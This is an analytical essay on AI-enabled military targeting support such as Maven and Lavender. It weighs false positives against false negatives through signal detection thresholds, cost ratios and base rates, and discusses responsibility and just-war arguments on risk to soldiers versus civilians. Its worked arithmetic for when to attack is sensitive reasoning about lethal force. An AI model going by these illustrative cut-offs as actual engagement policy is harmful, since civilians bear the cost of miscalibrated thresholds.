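# Responsibility and the weighting of errors in military systems that recommend engagements

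## What do these systems recommend, and what counts as an error?

A military decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends an action, which a person must then approve. Many of these actions are mundane, such as sending shells from one depot rather than another. The contested ones are engagements, meaning the use of a weapon against a particular person, vehicle, aircraft or place. The system can identify something as a target when it is not one (a false positive), or miss a real threat or lawful target (a false negative). Much of the argument about these systems concerns how much of one error an armed force should tolerate to reduce the other, and who is responsible for the result.

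Armed forces have used such software for decades. Older versions follow fixed rules. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and that always returns the same answer for the same inputs. Newer versions contain machine-learning models, which developers train on large volumes of data and which can pick a tank out of drone video or flag a phrase in an intercepted call. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, separate systems that only process intelligence from systems that nominate targets. Both kinds can make the same mistake with the same severity, they point out, but a nomination sits much closer to somebody's death. (Nadibaidze and her co-authors also caution that the word "support" takes for granted that the software helps the person using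 it, which is partly what is in dispute.)

A decision-support system differs from an autonomous weapon in the role of the person. There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. The American definition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, depends on the operator's role, not the machine's sophistication. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". It also covers weapons that an operator monitors and can override, as DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) shows. So a weapon that can attack unless a person stops it is autonomous, while a system that needs a person's approval for every attack is decision support.

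The same equipment can either recommend an engagement or carry it out by itself, depending on its mode. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) cite the American Patriot air-defence missile system as an example in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In manual mode, the system selects a target and the operator decides whether to fire, while in "auto-fire" mode the system fires by itself.

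US policy nevertheless depends on whether a system is classed as a weapon or as decision support, because the Pentagon's main rule on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, covers only weapon systems. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that this omission rests on a false presumption that software leaves human judgement intact if it only shapes a decision. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes counting targeting software itself as an autonomous weapon once it can select and engage targets without an operator. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, but no revised text appears to be public yet.

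### From sensor data to attack

Military doctrines divide targeting differently, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and drawing up lists, executing the mission, and assessing the damage. Autonomous weapons operate only during execution. Decision-support systems are reportedly already used in both target identification and execution, and they can also help assess damage.

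Rosen and Anderson-Samways trace a hypothetical recommendation through the middle of this cycle. In the identification step, analysts ask the system to find targets in an area, and it combines intercepted conversations between enemy commanders, satellite images of hidden vehicles, and social-media posts by civilians who have noticed unusual military traffic. In the nomination step, the system presents a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the damage to civilian surroundings. An analyst then selects one target and asks for ways to strike it, and the system pairs available aircraft or launchers with suitable munitions.

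Then new intelligence indicates that the target is about to move. The analyst asks the system again, this time only for forces already in the area. The munition they carry has a larger blast radius, so the system raises its damage estimate. The commander and a military lawyer must now weigh the chance that the target escapes against the added danger to bystanders. If the commander approves, software may handle the clerical step of transmitting the target's details and the order to fire.

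Earlier choices determine what an officer sees at the approval step: which data the system takes in, what pattern it looks for, and how it sorts the list. The officer can reject entries that were wrongly listed (false positives), but approval hardly guards against entries that were wrongly left off (false negatives) unless somebody is searching by other means.

The best-known American system that does this work is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed and the US government owns. It gathers intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps into one picture for commanders and analysts, according to UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*, which relays a Defense News report. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write that after approval, Maven passes target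 information and fire orders to artillery units through the software that already controls their guns. The US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps first tried Maven in August 2020, and the test did not go especially well. By 2022, they write, 20 people in the corps were doing targeting work that had taken 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

The number of Maven users has since grown from about 50,000 in January 2026 to over 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official's count reported in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In March the deputy defence secretary ordered the services to make Maven a program of record, which gives it a settled place in Pentagon planning and budgets. It has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief in Croxton (2026), *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*. NATO bought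 it for its European military headquarters in 2025, according to *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, a report by the Polish broadcaster TVN24.

The same AI chief, Cameron Stanley, told Harper's conference audience that Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days during Operation Epic Fury, the 2026 campaign against Iran. That is about 340 a day. But "helped" could mean anything from nominating a target to displaying a map of it, and the daily total does not show how long anyone spent on each decision, because many people work in parallel. More importantly, all these figures come from officials who favour the system, and they measure output rather than the share of recommendations that were wrong or that officers turned down.

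### Planned strikes, fleeting targets and self-defence

How bad a missed target is, and for whom, depends on the setting.

Planned strikes, which doctrine calls deliberate targeting, leave the most time. The US procedure for planning air strikes matches each target with weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling tankers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say the cycle takes 72 hours and usually covers hundreds of targets. If the system fails to nominate a rocket depot, probably nobody suffers that day. Soldiers, and sometimes civilians, may suffer if they come within range of those rockets in the following weeks. But the force may well find the depot in a later cycle before that happens, and some missed targets would never have hurt anyone.

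Other targets appear only while operations are under way, and attacks on them are dynamic targeting. A mortar crew fires, packs up and prepares to drive off. There is no time for the 72-hour procedure, and planners hold back only a small number of aircraft for such cases. If the system misses the crew, or the staff take too long to be sure, the likeliest victims are the soldiers whom the crew was shelling in the first place. The harm is closer in time than with the depot, and it is easier to say who will bear it. (Not every case is like this. When the fleeting target is a senior commander in a car, the cost of losing him is about as diffuse as that of the depot.)

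In self-defence, the enemy chooses when to attack. The clearest example is air defence, where a crew may have minutes or less to decide whether an object on the radar is an incoming missile, an airliner or one of their own jets. This is why air defence was automated early. Since the 1980s, Patriot and the naval system Aegis have been able to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically when their operators switch that mode on. If the crew fails to recognise a missile, it lands before they can correct the mistake.

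Who is at risk from a false negative depends on what is being defended. A warship's crew that holds its fire mainly endangers itself, while a battery that protects a city and holds its fire endangers residents, who never took on a soldier's dangers. Treating false negatives as harm to soldiers and false positives as harm to civilians is therefore a fair first approximation for planned strikes near a front line, but a poor one for the air defence of a town.

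### The error table

Setting the recommendation against the truth gives four cases.

| | It is a real threat or lawful target | It is a civilian, a civilian object or a friendly force |
|---|---|---|
| The system recommends an engagement | Correct recommendation | False positive |
| The system recommends nothing | False negative | Correctly left alone |

Errors are easier to identify for some targets than for others. An object on a radar screen either is or is not an incoming missile, and people generally find out which. But people can still disagree after a man's death about whether he belonged to an armed group. Lavender, an Israeli system that Wood and colleagues describe from press interviews with intelligence staff, scores individuals on indirect signs such as calling patterns, social-media connections and frequent changes of address. The number of false positives from such a system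 depends partly on who decides what counts as membership.

In an invented example of how the table works, a system examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 100 are rocket launchers. It recommends engaging 90 of the launchers and 10 civilian lorries, so it makes 10 false positives and 10 false negatives. Its maker could truthfully call it 98 percent accurate, because it classified 980 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, most of them lorries that it rightly ignored. Yet acting on one in ten of its recommendations would kill a lorry driver. An accuracy figure for such a system is of little use unless readers know which cells of the table were used to calculate it.

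The system's errors can also differ from the armed force's errors, because people decide whether to act on its recommendations. Blanchard and Bruun point out that an autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant, a false positive, will attack unless something prevents it, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same mistake does harm only if a person believes it and acts. In the example, if officers review the 100 recommendations and reject 5 of the 10 lorries, but also 9 of the 90 launchers because the pictures look doubtful, the force attacks 81 launchers and 5 lorries. Its false positives fall from 10 to 5, but its false negatives rise from 10 to 19, because the 9 rejected launchers are added to the 10 that the officers never saw. The review reduces the danger to lorry drivers and increases it for anyone in range of the launchers. Whether real operators reject the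 right recommendations is an empirical question, and automation bias, the habit of relying on an aid more than its accuracy warrants, is one reason to doubt that they do.

People can also cause wrong engagements, so a wrong engagement is not in itself evidence of a wrong recommendation. An officer may order an attack on something the system did not recommend attacking, or a weapon may hit the building next to a correctly identified target. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and the 2015 US air strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, as mistakes that military organisations made despite large staffs and rigorous procedures.

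The table leaves out one kind of civilian death. If a system correctly identifies a rocket launcher beside a block of flats and the strike kills six residents, the recommendation still counts as correct. Under the law of war, the deaths raise a separate question of proportionality, which is whether the civilian harm the attackers expected was excessive in relation to the military advantage. Software can get this wrong too, by underestimating the damage to the surroundings, and Rosen and Anderson-Samways rightly list this failure separately from misidentification.

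Mistaking civilians for targets and killing civilians who are near a target have different remedies, which is the practical reason to distinguish them. Greater certainty about the launcher would not have saved anyone in the flats, but a smaller weapon, a different hour or a decision not to attack might have. Nobody can calculate a false-positive rate from a civilian death toll, because the toll includes both kinds of death.

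### Causal, moral and legal responsibility

Suppose the system marks one of the five lorries as a launcher with high confidence. A captain has a minute to decide. She approves the strike, and the driver dies. This raises three questions about her, and people who argue about "responsibility" often mean different ones.

Her causal responsibility is the share of the outcome that her own choice determined, apart from any blame. If she examined the video and might well have refused, her share is considerable. If she approves whatever appears on the screen, her share is close to nothing, and the software and the people who configured it determined almost everything. Her moral responsibility is whether she deserves blame, which depends on what she knew, what she could have found out in a minute, and whether she could realistically have refused. The two can move in opposite directions, since a captain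 who approves everything has little causal share in any single death but may deserve a good deal of blame for working that way. Legal responsibility depends on whether a rule attaches consequences to the death, and that rule may apply to her, her commander, the manufacturer or her state. A court could clear her of any crime because her mistake was honest, and the state might still owe something to the driver's family.

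Now suppose she refuses, but the vehicle really is a launcher and its rockets kill four soldiers that evening. The same three questions apply to her refusal, but they are harder to answer because an enemy crew also chose to fire.

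## How is the balance between the two errors set, and who sets it?

An armed force could eliminate a system's false positives by switching it off, or its false negatives by having it flag everything. Any useful setting lies between these extremes, and signal detection theory describes the options. Researchers developed the theory in the 1950s, partly for radar operators who had to decide whether a faint blip was an aircraft or noise.

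### Overlapping evidence

Suppose software gives every vehicle in a drone video a score for how much it resembles a rocket launcher. Launchers score 66 on average and civilian lorries 40. But some launchers sit under netting and some lorries carry long pipes, so the scores vary. The scores in each group follow a bell-shaped curve, with about two-thirds of the vehicles within 10 points of the average. The two curves overlap, so a vehicle that scores 53 could be either a launcher or a lorry.

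Someone has to choose the score at which the software flags a vehicle.

| Cut-off score | Launchers flagged | Lorries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | 98% | 27% |
| 53 | 90% | 10% |
| 60 | 73% | 2% |

Raising the cut-off flags fewer lorries but misses more launchers, and lowering it does the reverse. Reducing both errors requires greater sensitivity, which is the gap between the two average scores divided by the spread of the scores (here 26/10, or 2.6). If a better camera raised the launchers' average to 76 and changed nothing else, a cut-off of 58 would flag 96 percent of launchers and 4 percent of lorries. So when officers complain about false alarms, the supplier can improve the system or just raise the cut-off and miss more launchers.

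### From costs to a threshold

To judge a cut-off, someone has to say how bad each error is. Let C_FP and C_FN measure how bad a false positive and a false negative are, and assume for now that correct decisions score zero on this scale. Let p be the probability that a given vehicle is a launcher.

If the force attacks, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If it holds back, it is wrong with probability p, and the expected cost is p × C_FN. Attacking is the less costly choice when

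(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Collecting the terms in p gives the rule: attack if

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 1), or 0.5, and the force should attack anything that is more likely than not to be a launcher. If killing a lorry driver by mistake is nine times as bad as missing a launcher, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 0.9. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to assign an absolute value to a life. The rule also works backwards, so a force that sets its threshold at 0.8 is behaving as though a wrong attack were four times as bad as a missed target.

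Correct attacks do have a cost when bystanders are near. If the attackers expect harm of size B to bystanders whether or not the target is real, the threshold becomes (C_FP + B) / (C_FP + C_FN). Once B exceeds C_FN, the threshold passes 1, and the attack is not worth its cost even if everyone is certain about the target. This is the launcher beside the block of flats. (A discount for the risks that soldiers accept, if one is defensible, would shrink C_FN and so raise the threshold too.)

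### Why most flags can be wrong

The value of p depends on both the score and the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything the system examines. A vehicle that scores 60 is probably a launcher if it is in a military column, but probably not if it is in a city's rush-hour traffic.

A hypothetical system that scores people, as Lavender does, examines 100,000 people, of whom 2,000 are combatants. It correctly flags 90 percent of the combatants, or 1,800 people, and wrongly flags 10 percent of the 98,000 civilians, or 9,800 people. About 16 percent of its flags are therefore correct, and an officer who approved them all would attack more than five civilians for every combatant.

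Yet the system is 90 percent accurate by three measures. It flags 90 percent of the combatants, it ignores 90 percent of everyone else, and it classifies 90,000 of the 100,000 people correctly. A program that flagged nobody would reach 98 percent on the third measure.

If these people's scores follow the same curves as those of the launchers and lorries, a higher cut-off gives a better but shorter list. The numbers are approximate.

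| Cut-off score | Combatants flagged, of 2,000 | Others flagged, of 98,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 | 1,800 | 9,800 | 16% |
| 60 | 1,450 | 2,230 | 39% |
| 68 | 840 | 250 | 77% |
| 76 | 320 | 16 | 95% |

Someone who scores 68 has an even chance of being a combatant, so a force that weighs the two errors equally should put its cut-off there. Someone who scores 76 has a chance of about 0.9, which suits the nine-to-one weighting. The share of correct flags is higher than the probability at the cut-off because most people on the list score well above the cut-off. The stricter force attacks 16 civilians instead of 250, but it leaves about 1,680 of the 2,000 combatants unattacked.

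American planners apparently expect to tolerate more error in a war at sea than in a city, according to *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview about Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven, which produced the Maven Smart System. The base rate can justify this even if civilians count for just as much. If commercial ships have had time to leave, and 95 percent of the remaining vessels are hostile, then a score of about 50 gives the same 0.9 probability that required a score of 76 among the 100,000 people. But the 95 percent is an estimate that somebody made before the software examined anything. If a fishing crew had no warning, the force will attack them on evidence that it would have dismissed elsewhere.

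### What the published accuracy figures measure

People who quote accuracy figures for Maven rarely specify which of these quantities they mean. The best-known figures come from Pentagon data in a 2024 Bloomberg report. According to Military Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its rate fell below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather. The 60 percent figure probably means that Maven recognised 60 of every 100 objects it should have recognised. If so, it mostly concerns false negatives, and we can't use it to work out how many lorries Maven misidentified as launchers.

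The comparison also leaves out the volume of imagery. An analyst who recognises 84 percent of what she looks at still misses everything in footage she never opens. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites a satellite company's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

Those accuracy figures are old, but there seem to be no newer public ones. CSIS writes that Maven's performance has improved dramatically since exercises in 2023 and 2024, but gives no accuracy figure. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which took over Maven's image-recognition models in 2022, claims in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* to have improved them to "meet or exceed" human performance, also without figures. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war with Iran, according to Newsmax's *AI at War*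 (2026).

Even a good published score would raise the question of what the testers had used. CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* argues that the Pentagon lacks a working collection of tests for military tasks, and that most AI tests use clean data and unambiguous questions. War is not like that, partly because the enemy hides things. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times in 2026 that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets, because the targets are camouflaged. (His drones are a different system from Maven, so his estimate does not confirm the Pentagon's figures, although Military Times treats the two as agreeing.)

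A confidence level on a screen is also not the same as p. In 2021 an Air Force general described an experimental targeting tool that was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions while reporting 90 percent confidence. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* recounts that its developers had trained it to find a single missile seen at an angle, and testers then used it to look for several from almost directly overhead. Such mismatches are hard to avoid because, as *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes, pictures of Russian or Chinese missiles are harder to get than pictures of pedestrians.

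Suppose the 25 percent was the share of the tool's identifications that were correct. An officer who trusted the display and thought she was applying a threshold of 0.9 would in fact have been attacking when the chance of a correct identification was 0.25. That makes sense only for someone who thinks missing a target is at least three times as bad as attacking the wrong one.

### Waiting for more information

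Officers often have a third option, to wait and look again. Suppose that waiting would settle the question for certain but would bring a loss W, because a mortar crew may fire again or a launcher may drive away. Waiting is better than attacking if W is less than (1 − p) × C_FP, and better than leaving the vehicle alone if W is less than p × C_FN.

With C_FP at 9, C_FN at 1 and W at 0.2, waiting is the best choice whenever p lies between 0.2 and about 0.98. Without the option of waiting, the force should attack once p reaches 0.9. So when waiting does little harm, a force should demand much more certainty before it attacks at once. Waiting is not worthwhile at any probability once W reaches 0.9 in this example, or C_FP × C_FN / (C_FP + C_FN) in general.

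W is close to zero for a rocket depot and substantial for a mortar crew. For a warship with a missile approaching, W rises every second until waiting has the same effect as not firing.

Another look rarely settles the matter, so the expected loss from the remaining errors has to be added to W. A second look is useful only if it could change the decision, and another pass by the same camera through the same cloud probably couldn't.

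Software can speed up the second look. Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026), another interview with Manson, recounts a strike that US forces were about to carry out when Maven's software picked out a farmer walking across a field. People took about 40 seconds to notice him, and the force called off the strike in time. This is one anecdote from the early years of the programme, but it shows how faster detection can save a civilian. A commander could also use the 40 seconds to attack sooner. Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, says AI has cut some processes from days or hours to seconds, as Bateman and Manson report. It has not said how much of the saved time goes into checking.

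### Who moves the threshold

Developers influence the balance between the two errors before any officer sees the system. Training adjusts a model to reduce a penalty, called a loss, on examples that people have labelled. If the developers set a larger penalty for missing a launcher than for wrongly flagging a lorry, the model will give doubtful vehicles higher scores. The developers, or whoever configures the system, then choose the score above which a box appears on the screen. Unmanned Systems Technology, a trade publication, holds that mission requirements should determine this cut-off. That puts the responsibility on the customer, who may never have stated a ratio between the two errors.

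Maven's first users in Somalia found that it flagged far too much. Its boxes flickered on and off because the software assessed each frame of video separately, and it was "picking up everything", Manson says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). Either a cut-off that was too low or poor sensitivity would produce this, and the early models did mistake trees for people and a cloud for a school bus. The analysts stopped using the software. The false positives therefore led to false negatives, because analysts who ignore every flag also ignore the correct ones.

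A low cut-off on the screen is defensible if people then apply a stricter one. Central Command's spokesperson calls the software's output "points of interest", a term that covers everything before a decision to target, according to Texas Public Radio. But checking takes time. The NGA's director said in March 2026 that Maven can generate 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system*. Twenty people who did nothing else would have 72 seconds to check each one. Developers and officers may also rely on each other to be strict. A developer who expects officers to filter the list will choose a low cut-off, while an officer who believes the developer has already filtered it will approve readily. Nobody then applies the 0.9 cut-off, even though each may be acting reasonably.

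Commanders move the threshold through rules of engagement, the orders that set when and against whom troops may use force. These can require a second source before an attack or reserve approval for a more senior officer. Commanders also move the threshold when they ask for more targets, even if nobody has decided that civilians matter less. In the example of the 100,000 people, a headquarters that wants about 1,100 names gets a list that is 77 percent right. If it wants 3,700, the staff have to lower the cut-off to 60, and the list is 39 percent right.

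Governments tend to set standards in words. In May 2013 the Obama administration adopted policy guidance for strikes on terrorism suspects outside the United States and areas of active hostilities. It required "near certainty" that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. This policy is separate from the law of war's own rule for cases of doubt. The guidance did not attach a number to "near certainty". If the phrase means a probability of 0.95, a wrong attack counts as 19 times as bad as a missed target. If it means 0.99, the ratio is 99, so two officials who both accept the standard could differ about fivefold on the weighting.

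A government can also change where its standard applies. In March 2017 the Trump administration declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which exempted strikes there from the 2013 guidance. Maven's software arrived in Somalia that December. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, found that civilian harm increased after the software was introduced, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. The increase is weak evidence that the software caused more harm, because the rules had loosened only months earlier and the number of strikes that Maven assisted remains classified. But Somalia was one of the first places where US forces used Maven, and the findings there do not support the claim that it made strikes more precise.

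Whoever sets the threshold needs to find out about mistakes to correct it, and missed targets are easier to discover than mistaken killings. A force usually learns that it missed a launcher when the launcher fires, but a lorry driver killed by mistake may remain in the records as an enemy unless somebody investigates.

Shabibi describes a disputed case from the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria. Maven's software detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A survivor, who lost an arm, says that he and his friends were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he is right, the attack was a false positive even though the software correctly detected a vehicle. Military Times reports that in early 2026 the defence secretary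 cut the staff of the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre by about 90 percent and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one, which leaves far fewer people to discover such errors.

### Can the costs go on one scale?

The formula requires a ratio between C_FP and C_FN, and it is reasonable to doubt that anyone can supply one. A false positive typically kills a particular person immediately, whereas after a false negative the enemy may kill many people or none, perhaps weeks later.

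Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, criticises the habit of translating legal and ethical judgements into numeric thresholds and statistical models. Her main subject is proportionality rather than identification, so her objection applies more to the costs than to p. One of her examples is the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which US commanders had to seek higher approval. Commanders can come to treat such a figure as an allowance. A commander with a limit of ten who expects nine deaths may stop asking whether nine is excessive, or whether a smaller bomb would do. Dorsey argues that decision-support systems, by adding speed and scale, are likely to entrench this way of thinking and its illusion of precision.

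Every threshold implies a weighting, whether or not anyone writes it down. An officer who attacks whenever she is "pretty sure" accepts some number of dead lorry drivers for each launcher destroyed. Leaving that number unstated does not reduce it, and makes it harder for others to challenge. An absolute rule against mistaken killing does not avoid the problem either, because a force that required certainty could never fire.

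This seems right, but it answers only part of Dorsey's objection. Although the formula can express the officer's behaviour as a ratio, it does not follow that one ratio should govern both the rocket depot and the incoming missile, or that a staff under pressure will remember how rough the number is once it appears on a screen. Dorsey could accept that every threshold implies a weighting and still want commanders to reason about each attack without being shown a figure.

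A range may be enough for many purposes. Someone who cannot say exactly how much worse a wrong attack is than a missed target may still be confident that it is between 5 and 100 times as bad. Those ratios give thresholds of 0.83 and 0.99. An attack when p is 0.6 is wrong on any weighting within the range, and a government could forbid it without settling the philosophical question. Between 0.83 and 0.99, the range does not settle whether to attack, and the officer needs the kind of judgement that Dorsey wants to protect. This assumes that the officer has a trustworthy estimate of p, which the users of the Air Force's tool did not have.

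## Does the risk that soldiers accept change how the errors should be weighed?

Whoever sets a threshold has to judge how bad a missed threat is compared with a wrong attack. Often the missed threat would kill soldiers and the wrong attack would kill civilians. Soldiers, unlike civilians, take on danger as part of their role, which raises the question of whether a soldier's death should count for less in the calculation.

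### A car at a checkpoint

Two soldiers guard a checkpoint. A car with four people in it approaches without slowing, and a decision-support system estimates the probability p that it is carrying a bomb. If the soldiers fire, they kill everyone in the car. If they hold their fire and the car has a bomb, the bomb kills both of them. Assume that everyone in a car with a bomb is an attacker, that attackers' deaths do not count, and that nobody else is nearby.

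Let w be the weight of a soldier's death relative to a civilian's. A false positive then costs 4 and a false negative costs 2w, so the rule from the previous section says to fire if

p > 4 / (4 + 2w)

| Weight of a soldier's death (w) | Threshold with four people in the car | Threshold with one person in the car |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

Suppose that 100 full cars reach such checkpoints, each with a p of 0.75. Firing at all of them kills the 100 civilians in the 25 innocent cars. Holding fire every time kills 150 soldiers. Someone who counts everyone equally would fire, but someone who counts a soldier as half a civilian would treat the 150 soldiers as equivalent to 75 civilians and hold fire.

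The number of passengers can matter more than any of these weights. At equal weights, the threshold drops from 0.67 to 0.33 if the car holds one person instead of four. With four people in the car, w would have to be 4 to lower the threshold that far. An officer concerned about how much weight soldiers' lives receive should probably first find out whether the system can count passengers.

### Richards and the cellars

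The best-known argument for asking soldiers to accept danger is Michael Walzer's, in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He started from the doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic moral theology. It holds that attackers are not to blame for civilian deaths they foresee but do not intend, as long as those deaths are not disproportionate. Walzer thought this excused soldiers too easily. *Risk Taking and Force Protection* (Luban 2011) describes the worry that a soldier could avoid blame by narrowing his intentions and then doing what he was about to do anyway. Walzer therefore required soldiers to intend not to harm civilians, and to show it by taking precautions that put them at greater risk.

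Walzer's example is Frank Richards, a First World War soldier whose job was to throw grenades into cellars in France in case Germans were hiding there. Richards worried about killing civilians, so he shouted a warning first, which gave any Germans inside a chance to come out shooting. Walzer thought this was what we expect of soldiers rather than heroism.

Most of this literature concerns bystanders near a correctly identified target, so some care is needed in applying its conclusions to false positives. The case of Richards and the cellars is an exception, because he did not know who was inside.

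In Luban's invented numbers, shouting a warning gives Richards a 50 percent chance of death or injury if there are Germans in the cellar. If there are civilians and he does not warn them, the grenade is certain to kill or injure them. Luban divides the civilians' added risk by the soldier's added risk to get what he calls the risk transfer ratio, which here is 2 to 1. But if only one occupied cellar in ten contains Germans, shouting a warning exposes Richards to a 5 percent risk, and Luban puts the ratio at 20 to 1. He thinks accepting a ratio that high would value civilian lives far too little.

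Luban's arithmetic is flawed because he multiplies Richards's risk by the chance that he will meet Germans but doesn't multiply the civilians' risk by the chance that they are there. This hardly matters in his example, where the corrected ratio is 18 to 1. But if nine cellars in ten contained Germans, his method would give about 2 to 1 in favour of a warning, while the corrected ratio would be about 0.2 to 1. With the correction, the same rule applies to the cellars as to the checkpoint. If a cellar would contain one civilian and everyone counts equally, Richards should warn unless the probability of Germans exceeds 1 / (1 + 0.5), or about 0.67.

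Luban's ratio also gives a way to interpret w. If soldiers may shift at most one unit of risk to civilians for each unit they spare themselves, w is 1. If they must accept a unit of risk to spare civilians half a unit, w is 0.5. Luban thinks the equal worth of lives supports the one-to-one limit. He adds that protecting the innocent is the core of a soldier's vocation, so honour may require a lower limit, perhaps a much lower one, though he does not give a number.

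He also argues that the size of the soldier's own risk matters, not just the ratio. It may be fair to ask Richards to accept a 5 percent chance of death or injury, but a 50 percent chance is too much.

This is awkward for the checkpoint case, because with w at 1 the rule requires the soldiers to hold fire at a p of 0.6 and accept a 60 percent chance of death. Luban would presumably not condemn them for firing. McMahan (2010) is stricter. In *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, he holds that a soldier who can save an innocent person only by killing another innocent person must not do it, even to save himself. But McMahan is discussing people known to be innocent, and the soldiers at the checkpoint think the car is more likely than not to kill them.

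Perhaps the two answer different questions. A frightened soldier who fires at a score of 0.6 may deserve an excuse, but that does not make 0.6 the right cut-off for the system. Luban notes that each of us has a personal reason to prefer our own life, but that an officer at headquarters who writes the rules of engagement has no such reason to prefer the soldier's. The same is true of an engineer who chooses the cut-off.

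Officers can also reduce the danger to soldiers before the car arrives. If a concrete barrier halves the chance that a bomb kills each soldier, then with soldiers and civilians weighted equally, the loss from a false negative falls from 2 to 1, and the threshold rises to 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8. The barrier protects innocent drivers as much as counting each soldier as half a civilian would, and it also makes the soldiers safer.

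### Putting one's own soldiers first

Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Walzer's in 2005. They argued that an army should put minimising injuries to its own civilians, and to foreign civilians under its effective control, before minimising injuries to its soldiers. Foreign civilians who are not under its control come after its soldiers. For the checkpoint, this means w is below 1 in a town that the army governs and above 1 in a foreign town that it is fighting its way into.

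If the ranking were an absolute priority, it would make w enormous in the second case and push the threshold towards zero, so soldiers could fire at almost any car. In a 2009 letter to The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin denied holding that the safety of "our" soldiers simply takes precedence over that of "their" civilians, and pointed to efforts to spare civilians during Israel's 2008–09 operation in Gaza, including more than 150,000 warning phone calls. They therefore need some measure of how much soldiers' safety counts relative to civilians' safety, which a ranking does not supply.

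Kasher and Yadlin (2016), in *Human Life in the War on Terrorism*, argue mainly from what a state owes the people it sends to fight. They hold that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, and that the state must have a compelling answer when he asks why it is risking his life. They illustrate this with two countries that obey the law of war equally well, one of which owes its soldiers a justification for each danger while the other uses them as cannon fodder. They say it would be absurd to see no moral difference between the two. They also blame fighters who hide among civilians for creating the risk.

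Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that soldiers may shift the risk to the driver of a car. McMahan imagines that his mother sends him on a dangerous errand and, because she has a duty to protect him, tells him to protect himself even if bystanders get hurt. Her duty cannot give him a permission to hurt strangers that an orphan would lack. McMahan also argues that if the burden of defence is too great for a state to impose on its own citizens, it is too great to impose on foreigners. He adds that the argument would give priority to Israeli soldiers but never to Palestinian fighters, however just their cause, because the fighters have no state with a duty to protect them. Luban argues that if citizenship is what entitles a soldier to shift risk, then, oddly, a foreign mercenary in the same army would owe enemy civilians more care than the citizen beside him.

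Avishai Margalit, an Israeli philosopher, joined Walzer in attacking the ranking in 2009. As Luban recounts, they imagine that the militant group Hezbollah captures a kibbutz and the Israeli army has to retake it. First the hostages are Israelis, then American Jews who support Israel, then American Jews who have come to protest against it, and finally villagers Hezbollah has brought from Lebanon as human shields. Margalit and Walzer see no reason for soldiers to take less care in any of these cases. *Bombing civilians* (Rocker, 2009) quotes their guideline that an army should fight among foreign non-combatants as carefully as if they were its own citizens.

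Kasher and Yadlin replied that the kibbutz is in Israel and therefore under Israeli control, so their ranking already protects everyone in it. Margalit and Walzer responded that an army in control of a place does not need to attack it. In 2016 Kasher and Yadlin answered that control depends on the ability to impose one's will, if necessary through battle, and that Israel lacks that ability in Gaza even during large operations. Their ranking therefore makes the weight of a civilian's life depend on a contested judgement about who controls the area, which makes it a poor rule to build into software.

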